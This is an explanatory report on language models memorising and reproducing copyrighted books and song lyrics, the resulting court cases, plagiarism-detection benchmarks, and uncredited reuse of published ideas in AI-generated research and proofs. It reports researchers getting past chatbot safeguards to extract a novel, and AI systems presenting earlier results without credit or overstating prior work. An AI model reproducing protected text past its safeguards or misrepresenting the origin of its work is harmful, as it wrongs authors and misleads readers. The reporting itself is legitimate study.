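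The test supplies real text from the book at every step, so high coverage alone does not mean that a user could obtain the book. The team therefore tried to generate *Harry Potter* from only the opening words of the first chapter. Llama 3.1 70B generated the whole 304-page novel, with some help from the software at chapter breaks. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match, and most differences were in spelling and formatting. This was the most extreme case the team found.

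### Books in commercial chatbots

Commercial systems have safeguards that downloadable base models lack, including output filters and training to refuse requests to reproduce training text. Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each system the beginning of a book, asked for the continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the team had to bypass the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

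Near-verbatim recall (nv-recall) is the share of a book that a model's output reproduces in long blocks. For the first *Harry Potter* book, it was 95.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% for Grok 3 and 4.0% for GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run with the settings that had worked best for that model.

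These results are not typical of books either, because the team mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B had already memorised heavily. Even so, most of the team's attempts on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of four books, two of them copyrighted and two out of copyright, but the experiment does not show that a commercial chatbot could do this for most novels.

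The team notified the four companies in September 2025 and found in December that the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of texts, can also restore a model's recall of long passages from books that it would not otherwise reproduce.

All four of these chatbots now have successors, but the tests of later models are smaller. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports how nine models completed 30 well-known riddles. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of them almost word for word. Four models, including GPT-5.4 and the older GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reproduced 27% to 30%. Newer models evidently still memorise famous short texts. But a riddle is only a sentence or two long and exists in many copies, so the result is weak evidence about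 novels.

A second test, in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), used longer and less famous texts. Researchers gave OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-6-sol, the titles and abstracts of published papers and had them write the rest. Some of the papers came from a 2019 conference and were probably in the training data. Apart from phrases in the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word runs with the originals. This is reassuring about ordinary requests for academic prose, but the researchers did not try to extract the papers, and a search for 13-word runs cannot detect paraphrase.

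### Reproduction in court

The Munich Regional Court has gone further than any other court in treating memorised text as copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine German songs. On 11 November 2025 the court largely ruled in GEMA's favour. It held that memorising the lyrics in the models and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers both infringed copyright, as RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI* reported.

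Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, simply asking for the text or refrain of a named song was enough to produce them. The court considered the lyrics too long and complex to have been reproduced by coincidence. It also rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model that represented each song.

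Simple prompts matter because elaborate ones can make a model produce text it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues used a program that searches for a prompt that elicits a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 13B produce a well-known remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, and also one of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. Success with such a search therefore doesn't show that the model memorised the text. A song title, by contrast, contains too little information to supply the lyrics.

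ChatGPT sometimes got the lyrics wrong. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court dismissed GEMA's separate claim that the chatbot had violated songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. An altered lyric under the writer's name is partly copying and partly misattribution, but GEMA won only on the copying.

The ruling is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de, reported on 31 July 2026 that the appeal was still open. The article also reported that the Munich Regional Court had largely ruled for GEMA in a similar case against the music generator Suno, over six songs. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court in the OpenAI case mentioned a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25,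 which was to clarify how EU law on reproduction applies to language models.

American authors have so far had less success, partly because they did not show such outputs. In 2025 judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled that training a model on books can be fair use. Ahmed and colleagues point out that both judges said the authors had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. The same issue arises in the New York Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI and in a suit by music publishers against Anthropic.

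The study of Books3 suggests why such evidence was hard to find in the case against Meta. The models had memorised almost nothing of *Sandman Slim* or most other books by the plaintiffs. But with long enough prompts, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by another plaintiff. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which many copyright owners rely on common facts, are badly suited to claims about memorisation.

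An author who did have such outputs would need to show only substantial similarity, not a perfect copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that a model can sometimes produce a near-verbatim copy of a work even when nobody can extract it exactly. Liu, the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg and their colleagues argue that easy extraction would weaken a developer's fair use defence, because readers could use the output in place of the book. Cooper replies that his team's method is a poor substitute for buying the book, because it requires a copy to write the prompts, returns scattered fragments and, by his estimate, costs hundreds of dollars.

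That reply does not apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, which continued *Harry Potter* on request. The effort needed to extract a copy may also affect who is liable. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the case against a developer is stronger when simple prompts produce a copy, and that a user who runs thousands of prompts to get one should bear some responsibility.

### Repetition, fame and model size

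Repetition in the training data makes copying more likely, but it is far from a complete explanation. Barmina and colleagues looked up the beginnings of long matches and found that the median beginning occurred between 10 and 149 times in Comma's corpus, depending on the input and the model, and between 18 and 71 times in OLMo 3's. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) describes a model trained on the titles of Japanese news articles. The logarithm of a title's frequency in the training data had a correlation of about 0.3 with how closely the model reproduced it, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

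Models reproduce more of famous books partly because people quote those books all over the web. The seven largest models in the study of Books3 memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain well-known quotations. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the number of ratings a book had on Goodreads and the share of it that their models reproduced. They used the disputed measure that counts five-word matches, so the exact figure is uncertain, but a positive correlation is consistent with the results for *Harry Potter* and *1984*.

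Quotations on the web do not easily explain the longest passages, however. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted. About 90% of those longer than 150 words had no exact match, and about 13% had no match even when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. But 80 of the 81 test books were in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. The developers of these models have not disclosed their full training data, but the most likely explanation is that it included complete copies of many of the books.

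*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) found that models recalled the beginnings of repeated excerpts much better than passages from random places in them. Someone who tests only the opening of a work may therefore overestimate how much of it a model can reproduce.

Larger models usually memorise more. In the same study, a model with 1 billion weights reproduced less than one with 3 billion trained under identical conditions. But size does not reliably predict memorisation when the models come from different developers. Qwen 2.5 72B's coverage of *The Alchemist* was 5.8%, while the slightly smaller Llama 3.1 70B's was 49.1%. Among Meta's models of similar size, newer generations generally memorised more of a given book than older ones. In the test with riddles, Qwen3.5 397B reproduced only one of the 30 almost word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B, less than a fifth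 of its size, reproduced three. The Qwen model gave close paraphrases of many of the others, which a search for copied words would not count.

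## How is a source found when its words have been changed?

To trace a disguised paraphrase, a checker has to find documents the text could derive from, then judge whether any of them overlaps with it too closely for coincidence. When a passage is copied word for word, one search does both, because a long match identifies the source and is also the evidence of copying. Rewording removes the long match, so the two steps have to be done separately. Current tools are fairly good at recognising a reworked paper when given the original for comparison, but they often fail to find the original in the published literature.

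### Searching for candidates

Researchers call the search step source retrieval. The software has to score every document in a large collection, so it uses fast, rather crude methods.

The usual way to match words is BM25, a formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. It ignores word order, so rearranging sentences makes no difference, and it gives more weight to rare words. If a word occurs in n of the N documents in a collection, its weight is:

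ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

In a collection of 100,000 articles, BM25 gives a weight of about 0.7 to a word that occurs in half of them and about 9.2 to a word that occurs in only ten. One shared technical term therefore counts as much as about 13 common words. The full formula also gives less credit for each further repetition of a word and adjusts for document length. BM25 finds many paraphrases because a reworded scientific text usually keeps its technical terms.

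Embeddings, the meaning vectors that retrieval-augmented systems also use, can match texts that have no words in common. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", for example, have similar ones. A program compares two vectors a and b by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated. But two people who write independently about the same topic also produce texts with similar embeddings. A single vector for a long paper also blends all its sections, which can hide a source that contributed only one section.

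Many systems use both methods and merge the two lists, often by reciprocal rank fusion. A document gets 1 / (60 + r) points from each list, where r is its rank on that list. A document ranked third on both lists gets 0.0317 points, while one ranked first on one list and tenth on the other gets 0.0307.

### Judging a candidate

Slower methods can then examine the documents near the top of the list. A reranker is a model that reads a passage from the suspicious text together with one from a candidate document and scores how well they match. Sentence alignment pairs each sentence of the suspicious text with the most similar sentence in the candidate, drops the weak pairs and joins neighbouring pairs into passages, which a person can read side by side.

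A checker can also ask a chatbot whether one text plagiarises another. GPT-4 Turbo did well at this on PlagBench, a set of 46,500 synthetic text pairs covering copying, paraphrasing and summarising. But a high detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known. When Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Representational Similarity*, gave PlagBench-style prompts to the small model Llama 3 8B, it labelled nearly every pair of documents as plagiarism, including over 99% of the pairs that contained none. For fiction, the 2024 benchmark CopyBench measures whether a model's stories reuse the events and characters of existing books as well as their sentences.

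Guo and colleagues proposed a different test, which measures how much a candidate source helps a model predict the suspicious text. They ran a language model over the text twice, once on its own and once with the candidate placed in front of it. For a token xₜ and a candidate source S, the gain is:

gₜ = log Pr(xₜ | S, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − log Pr(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

If the source raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. A document's score is the average gain over all its tokens, or over only the tokens with the largest gains. The second average helps when a text reuses the source in only a few places. To check that the score responds to real reuse, the team took 300 plagiarised documents and replaced part of each source with unrelated news text. The gain on plagiarised passages rose as they kept more of the true source, while the gain on newly written passages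 stayed near zero.

On 6,791 pairs of scientific documents, one version of this test caught 97% of the plagiarised pairs and wrongly flagged 20% of the others. A simple measure of shared character sequences caught 96% but wrongly flagged 39%, and an embedding model caught 95% and wrongly flagged 66%. The embedding model probably wrongly flagged so many pairs because the documents in them were also on similar topics.

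The new test can also mistake a shared topic for plagiarism. On 1,600 pairs of news articles about the same event, the version that uses the average gain flagged 63% of pairs as plagiarism, while a classifier trained on the whole pattern of gains flagged two pairs (0.125%). The 97% detection rate and the 0.125% false-alarm rate come from different versions of the method, so a user should not expect both at once.

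### Why a detector of AI-written text does not help

Programs such as DetectGPT estimate whether a language model wrote a text, for example from the probability a model assigns to its exact wording. This doesn't show whether the text depends on someone else's work. A model can write a paragraph that has no particular source, and a plagiarised paragraph may no longer resemble a model's style after a person rewrites it. Many researchers now use AI legitimately to polish or expand their own prose, so a plagiarism checker that relied on such a detector would flag honest authors as plagiarists.

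PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, ran plagiarism tasks from 2009 to 2015 and revived them in 2025 for text reworded by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 78,038 pairs of papers from the repository arXiv. In most pairs, the organisers replaced between 20% and 100% of one paper's paragraphs with paragraphs from the other, reworded by versions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral. In 18,939 pairs, a model reworded some of a paper's own paragraphs without using the other paper. A detector of AI-written text would tend to flag those paragraphs even though they are not plagiarised.

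The 2025 competitors were given both papers in each pair, so they only had to match each plagiarised paragraph to its source. All four teams matched sentences by similarity and merged neighbouring matches. The best overall result came from a baseline that the organisers added later, which compared whole paragraphs using the embedding model Linq-Embed-Mistral. It found just over 80% of the plagiarised text, but only 45% to 58% of what it flagged was plagiarised, depending on how the organisers averaged the results. A program from the 2012 competition that looks for shared sequences of words found at most 8% of the plagiarised text. Shared wording may be enough to show that two papers are connected, as in the test by Guo and colleagues, but it is a poor way to identify reworded paragraphs.

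Two other embedding baselines flagged the honestly reworded paragraphs more often than the plagiarised ones, in one case about twice as often. The teams' own systems flagged honest paragraphs less often than plagiarised ones.

None of the 2025 methods transferred well to older data. On the 2012 competition's documents, the Linq baseline's main score fell from 0.53 to 0.14, while the old word-matching program scored 0.22. Much of the drop came from a penalty for reporting one case of plagiarism in several pieces, since the baseline split each case into about eight. Without the penalty, its score would have fallen only from about 0.58 to 0.43.

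### The PAN 2026 competition

The organisers then changed the task, because plagiarists rarely insert someone else's paragraphs into a finished paper and checkers seldom know in advance which source to look at. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) adds that the exact boundaries of a plagiarised paragraph mean less when a model can rephrase it thoroughly. So in 2026 competitors had to find the sources of 200 generated papers in a collection of arXiv articles. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, put the collection at 100,000 articles, while Guo and colleagues count 86,822.

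Each of the 200 papers combines two to four sources. The organisers picked sets of related articles, left out near-duplicates, and divided the sets among four models: GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 27B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. The model worked through a set in steps:

1. Merge the abstracts of the first two articles.
2. Shorten the merged abstract to about a third of its length, so that it reads like one coherent study.
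3. Write a full paper from the shortened abstract and the two articles.
4. If there is another source, repeat the process with the new paper and that source.

The last source usually left the clearest traces because of the repeated merging, so the organisers gave it the highest relevance grade. For a paper with three sources, the last source is graded 2 and the other two are graded 1.

The organisers measured success mainly in two ways. Recall@100 is the share of a paper's true sources that appear among a system's first 100 results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG@10, covers only the first ten results and gives more credit for important sources and for high ranks. If relᵢ is the grade of the document at rank i, or zero for a document that is not a source, then:

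DCG@10 = Σ (2^relᵢ − 1) / log₂(i + 1), summed over ranks 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the DCG@10 of a perfect list

Suppose a paper has three sources and a system finds only the main one, at rank 1. That source is worth 2² − 1 = 3, so DCG is 3 / log₂ 2 = 3. A perfect list would also have the other two sources, worth 1 each, at ranks 2 and 3. Its DCG would be 3 + 1 / log₂ 3 + 1 / log₂ 4, or 4.13, so the system's nDCG@10 is 3 / 4.13 = 0.73. A system can therefore get a seemingly good score while missing two of the three sources, and recall is needed to show how many it found.

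Six teams submitted 26 runs. The table compares the best runs of three teams with the organisers' baselines.

| System | nDCG@10 | Recall@10 | Recall@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JLP: BM25 and embeddings, searching by single sentences | 0.799 | 0.854 | 0.963 |
| ENGsTF: BM25 and embeddings, with a reranker | 0.642 | 0.671 | 0.840 |
| FosuAI: BM25, searching by paragraphs | 0.626 | 0.630 | Returned only 10 results |
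| Baseline: plain BM25 | 0.553 | 0.577 | 0.782 |
| Baseline: Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.445 | 0.726 |
| Baseline: matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.170 | 0.220 |

Another team, which did not describe its method, scored 0.643 on nDCG@10. Four of the six teams beat plain BM25, which did much better than the Linq embeddings that had won the year before. About two thirds of the papers drew on physics and most of the rest on computer science. In both fields, a few unusual terms can identify a source even after heavy rewording.

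The winning team, JLP, used each sentence of the suspicious paper as a separate query and added up the results. On 200 practice papers the team had generated to tune the system, single sentences worked better than any longer passage or the full document. A sentence is likely to draw on only one source, whereas a query made from the whole paper mixes them all. This mainly helped JLP find the minor sources. Most other teams had a cluster of papers for which they found only the main source of three, as in the worked example, but JLP did not.

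Guo and colleagues later got a similar benefit from shorter queries. Searching by sentence instead of by full document raised one embedding model's nDCG@10 from 0.448 to 0.624. The Linq model reached 0.743 when they compared sentences with short chunks of each article, so its poor result in the competition was largely due to how the organisers used it.

A reranker helped ENGsTF only when the team blended its scores with the search scores. When the reranker's scores replaced the search scores, nDCG@10 fell from 0.613 to 0.491. Perhaps the reranker ranked passages that were relevant to the topic above passages that the paper had actually used.

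Guo and colleagues had more success reordering the top 1,000 candidates by how well each helped a model predict the suspicious paper. Their nDCG@10 was 0.832, above the winner's 0.799, with the same recall@100 of 0.963. The comparison is approximate because they evaluated their system separately, and their own run of plain BM25 scored 0.496 instead of the official 0.553.

All these figures are probably higher than they would be for real plagiarism, because the organisers selected papers whose sources were traceable. They started with 898 usable papers, discarded the shortest, and had two models score the rest on criteria including the number of searchable clues in the text. A third model used the scores to choose 50 papers from each generator. Even so, one of the 200 chosen papers had no obvious connection to its supposed sources.

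A second set of papers had fewer controls. The organisers gave GPT-OSS three complete articles in one prompt, told it to combine them into a new paper, and removed only faulty outputs. Their first published results included invalid papers, and the corrected results cover 543 papers. On those, plain BM25 scored 0.477 on nDCG@10, and the best run scored 0.729. The best run with a published description was FosuAI's paragraph search, at 0.699. The organisers did not have the code for JLP's winning method, so they could not test it on this set.

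These scores are not directly comparable with those for the main set because all three sources have the same relevance grade here, so finding one of them at rank 1 scores 0.47 instead of 0.73. The rank of the first true source is easier to compare. Its reciprocal averaged 0.832 for plain BM25 on the main set but 0.570 on the second, so the first true source tended to rank lower there. The model could ignore a source or invent material, and the organisers were unsure whether some of these papers still contained enough of their sources to count as plagiarism.

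### What experts found when they looked for sources

PAN's organisers created the plagiarised text themselves, so their results do not show whether AI systems plagiarise without being asked. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) investigated this with human readers. Si and colleagues had earlier reported that experts rated AI-generated research proposals as more novel than proposals by people. Gupta and Pruthi suspected that those experts had missed disguised sources because they were not looking for any.

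Gupta and Pruthi recruited 13 experts, told them to presume plagiarism, and had them search for earlier work that matched 50 AI-written research documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents with a system built by Si and colleagues, who had instructed the model not to copy the papers it retrieved. The other 14 were examples from two earlier studies. The experts rated each document from 1, for completely novel, to 5, for a method that corresponded point by point to an existing one. A 4 meant that the document borrowed heavily from a few earlier works. When an expert gave a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source papers' authors whether they agreed.

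The source authors confirmed that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) were copied or heavily borrowed. Including unconfirmed cases, the total was 18 (36%). None of these documents credited the source. The experts gave only two of the 50 the lowest rating, which meant the work was completely novel.

One objection is that the experts were primed to find plagiarism, and people who expect it may treat an ordinary resemblance as proof. The paper's peer reviewers asked why the study had not included human-written proposals or proposals known to be original. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to looking for bugs in software, where someone who expects bugs finds more real ones. That is a fair defence of the individual cases, since anyone can compare the two papers. Confirmation by the source authors also helps, although they were responding to an accusation someone else had made and had an interest in receiving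 credit.

The comparison with human work is much weaker. In reply to reviewers of their own paper, Gupta and Pruthi used a model to search the peer reviews of 990 papers submitted to four conferences in 2016 and 2017. The conference reviewers had raised concerns about serious overlap for 0.8% to 6.3% of the papers, depending on the conference. But they had not been told to presume plagiarism, so the instructions could explain part of the gap between 6.3% and 24%.

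The choice of documents also affects the 24% rate. Twelve experts each assessed three proposals picked from five in their area. Gupta, who counts as one of the 13 experts, had assessed ten of the earlier examples during exploratory work and found substantial overlap in six. If the source authors confirmed all six, they make up half of the confirmed cases, and the rate among the other 40 documents is 15%. However, the experts probably missed some sources, which would make the rate too low. They could recognise only sources that they knew or managed to find, often after more than an hour on a single document. The study gives good evidence that readers can overlook disguised sources, but its 24% is not a reliable estimate of how often AI systems plagiarise.

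### Why retrieval is the bottleneck

Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could do the experts' job. They had GPT-4o write 480 proposals, each a deliberate plagiarism of one known paper, and tried several kinds of detector:

| Detector | Share of sources identified |
|---|---|
| A language model given the source paper | About 89% |
| A language model with a search engine for academic papers | 51% to 69% |
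| Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker | None of 36 |
| OpenScholar, an AI system for searching scientific literature | None of 36 |

The first two rows allow a rough estimate of where the search-assisted models failed. To catch a plagiarised proposal, a system has to find the source and then recognise it:

Pr(caught) = Pr(found) × Pr(recognised, if found)

If a model recognises 89% of the sources it is given, detection rates of 51% and 69% imply that the search found about 57% and 78% of the sources, respectively. The search therefore missed roughly a fifth to two fifths of them, while the models failed to recognise only about a tenth of those they were given. Improving the search would therefore help more than improving the models' recognition. Turnitin is an extreme case because it mainly looks for matching text, and these proposals contained little of it.

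PAN makes the search easier than it is in practice, so JLP's recall@100 of 0.963 does not show that search is solved. Every source is certain to be among PAN's 100,000 articles, and the software has the full text of each one. The published literature runs to many millions of papers, some of them behind paywalls or in other languages. A source may also be a thesis, a blog post or an unpublished draft, which is a recurring difficulty in disputes over credit for AI-generated mathematics. PAN's 2026 competitors also knew that every paper they received was plagiarised. Outside a competition, a system returns a list of the most similar papers even for original work, and someone has to decide whether any of them is really a source.

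Finding a source in the first 100 search results is useful only if a person or program can then examine those 100 papers. At an hour per paper, this would take an expert more than two working weeks.

### Tests with newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the expert search with newer models. The closest is *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (Saraogi, Singhee and Kumar, 2026), in which six experts rated proposals from five systems for novelty. Systems modelled on Google's Co-Scientist and built on Gemini 3 Pro each averaged 4.17 out of 5, and one built on GPT-5.1 averaged 3.83. A simpler method, in which a model criticised and revised its own drafts, averaged 2.17. Saraogi and colleagues take this as evidence that multi-step systems plagiarise less. But the experts did not search for sources, and Gupta and Pruthi's main finding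 was that readers who are not searching tend to miss them. The high scores could mean either that the newer systems are more original or that their sources are harder to recognise.

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how well newer models judge a source. The researchers tested the novelty checks that automated research systems use to discard unoriginal ideas. They took 95 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference, all too recent to be in the training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judging model. They had the same model disguise each paper as a new proposal in four ways, from a change of voice to complete restructuring from a different theoretical starting point. At most 2% of the six-word sequences in a disguised version could come from the original. Each check then compared the proposal with a pool of up to 20 papers that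 included the source.

Liu and colleagues ran each check on 380 disguised proposals twice, once with the source in the pool of earlier papers and once with it removed. A check developed by Si and colleagues rejected all 380 with the source present and 359 without it, so the source made hardly any difference. A new method, ClaimNov, rejected 367 with the source and only 18 without it, and it named the correct source in 366 cases. ClaimNov breaks a proposal into two or three claimed contributions, rates how fully each earlier paper covers each one, and gives the ratings to the judging model. CoI-Agent, another existing check, did almost as well, rejecting 368 with the source and 31 without it.

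A 2026 model can therefore recognise a thoroughly disguised paper in a small pool, which fits Gupta and Pruthi's result for models that were given the source. The test may somewhat overstate the model's ability, since the same model wrote the disguised versions. It also hardly involves retrieval, because there were only 20 papers to choose from.

Judging which candidate is the source is harder when a proposal reuses only one idea. Liu and colleagues also rewrote 160 conference submissions from 2022 and 2023 as proposals. A reviewer of each submission had objected that a particular earlier paper already contained one of its contributions. ClaimNov ranked that paper first out of about 20 in only 21% of cases, and a plain embedding search did so in 37%. The check by Si and colleagues named it in 47%, but only by rejecting about 80% of the proposals. Some of the reviewers may have been wrong,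 so some of the misses may not be errors. Still, retrieval is clearly the main bottleneck only when a text reworks a whole paper, because software has trouble identifying the source of a single borrowed idea even among about 20 candidates.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and report a source where there is none. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked models about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to give a direct judgement, it correctly called 98% of the questions unstudied, but in ordinary answers it said so plainly only 8% of the time. The models also tended to exaggerate what related papers had established, though they recognised most of these exaggerations when they checked the full text of each cited paper separately. Building the answer from the model's direct judgement and these separate checks raised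 the share of plain, correct statements from 8% to 95%. A checker who asks a chatbot whether an idea already exists should therefore read the papers it names before accusing anyone.

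## How often do AI systems reuse published ideas without credit?

Nobody has measured a general rate. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where experts can often trace a step in a proof to the paper that introduced it. AI systems have produced solutions that were already in the literature, and experts have found uncredited ideas in some of the most celebrated AI-generated proofs of 2026. The disputes over those proofs are only about credit, because the proofs are correct and their theorems are new.

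### Old solutions to "open" problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a public website. A problem marked "open" there may already have a solution in a paper that nobody has connected with it. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure and forgotten until the website popularised them, and that they were solved with small changes to well-known techniques.

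In January 2026, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that they had tried 700 of the open problems. They used the company's Gemini model to propose solutions and screen out weak ones, and human experts judged the rest for correctness and novelty. The team settled or made progress on 13 problems. The abstract counts five seemingly new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. The revision of 5 February reclassified the solution to Problem 935 as an independent rediscovery, and its main text counts four new solutions and nine old ones. The team concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

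The old solutions raise a question of credit only when the system doesn't name the earlier paper. Sometimes it wrote out a solution as its own work, and people discovered the earlier one afterwards. Feng and colleagues warn that this could be "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a solution it absorbed in training without acknowledging it. They searched the logs of the system's work for signs that it had taken the solution directly from a published source. This check can reveal that the system looked up a paper, but it can't rule out that the model recalled the solution from its training.

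Nine of the 13 solutions (69%) were old, but these include some from papers that the system correctly identified and others that it may have worked out itself, so 69% is not a plagiarism rate.

It can be hard to tell whether a model recalled a proof or worked it out. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, including Problem 397. According to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Problem 397 was also a question on the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Competition problems circulate online with their solutions, so the model may well have seen this one. But such tests use problems that a gifted teenager can solve in a few hours, and a strong model could solve one without having seen the answer.

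Some AI-generated solutions are only partly new. Liu describes Problem 728 as open but minor, and solvable by known methods. The AI's solution was the first to address the problem explicitly, but its method closely resembled that of a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance. Pomerance later wrote a note showing that the paper's methods also solve the problem. The solution would pass an audit that checked only whether the theorem was new, but might fail one that checked the method.

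AI has also helped restore credit for many forgotten results. The mathematician Terence Tao started a public page that tracks AI contributions to Erdős problems. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 of these problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through a form of literature search. For example, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used ChatGPT to find forgotten solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more. Most problems counted as "solved with AI" are therefore cases in which a model pointed to someone else's work rather than hiding the source.

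### Missing references in the unit distance proof

The problems above were mostly minor. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had settled a famous one, which Erdős posed in 1946. Given n points in a plane, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős conjectured that the number can grow only slightly faster than n itself, or in mathematical notation:

number of unit distances ≤ n^(1 + o(1))

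Here o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. The model disproved this by constructing larger and larger sets of n points with at least n^(1 + ε) unit distances, where ε is a fixed positive number. Any such ε refutes the conjecture, however small. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), written by nine mathematicians, gives a simplified version of the disproof in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

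Erdős's own best arrangement was a square grid. Its points correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The new proof replaces these with larger number systems, called number fields, and projects part of each one onto the plane. If a number has absolute value 1, then adding it to any point gives another point exactly one unit away. The proof therefore needs number fields that contain many such numbers but remain under control as they grow. Most of the tools for building them already existed:

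| Ingredient of the proof | Earlier work | How the AI-generated proof used it |
|---|---|---|
| An endless tower of number fields that stay under control as they grow | Golod and Shafarevich; Lenstra later used such towers to build codes | To place points in a plane |
| Prime numbers that split into many factors in every field of the tower | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna | In a weaker form than the published one |
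| A counting argument that produces numbers with special sizes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh | To produce many numbers, where they had needed only one |

Alon and colleagues identify the use of ever larger number fields and the two lemmas that connect the tools to the geometry as novel. Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

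Another of the nine, Melanie Matchett Wood, objected that OpenAI's paper did not properly reference closely related ideas in the literature. Wood writes that if a human author had left them out, colleagues would assume the author did not know the earlier work. That assumption is hard to make about a model that is "in some sense" familiar with all of it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Wood said it would be "professional malpractice" for a human who knew those results to leave them uncredited.

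Victor Wang, another co-author, believes that the model's chain of thought, the working text it wrote before its answer, probably shows that it used the papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. This is better evidence of influence than a resemblance between finished proofs, because it concerns how the model reached the result. But people at OpenAI refined the published paper's exposition with Codex, the company's coding tool, and could have added the references then.

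### The dispute over ten results

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI released ten more results, which came from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI originally claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade", as Willison (2026) quoted it that day. Specialists soon disputed this claim for two of the ten problems.

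One of the two is about sphere packing, or how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Mathematicians prove upper limits on this density using functions named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, and OpenAI's paper improved the best limit known for high dimensions. On its second page, the paper applies a standard operation called the Mellin transform to these functions, a step OpenAI presented as the first new idea of the work. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University recognised the step. Miller (2026) pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* that it appears prominently in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite.

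Miller was "deeply impressed" by the result itself but complained that a web search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" returned the 2016 paper as its first hit. Miller argues that the model must have trained on the paper, because the literature on these functions is too small for anyone to overlook it. This is likely but unproven, since someone who knows both the functions and the transform could think of combining them. Whether the model trained on the paper matters more for blame than for credit, because mathematicians normally acknowledge an earlier argument once they learn of it, even if they found their own independently. A single search would have turned this one up.

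Miller went further in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, calling the problem "completely systematic" and a sign of research misconduct. The published evidence for that is thin. In his statement, Miller says he stopped checking after the second page. He suggests that either OpenAI was careless or, as he would like to believe, its model has digested the literature so thoroughly that it can no longer find the right citations. Neither explanation involves intent, although recklessness is enough for a misconduct finding under US rules.

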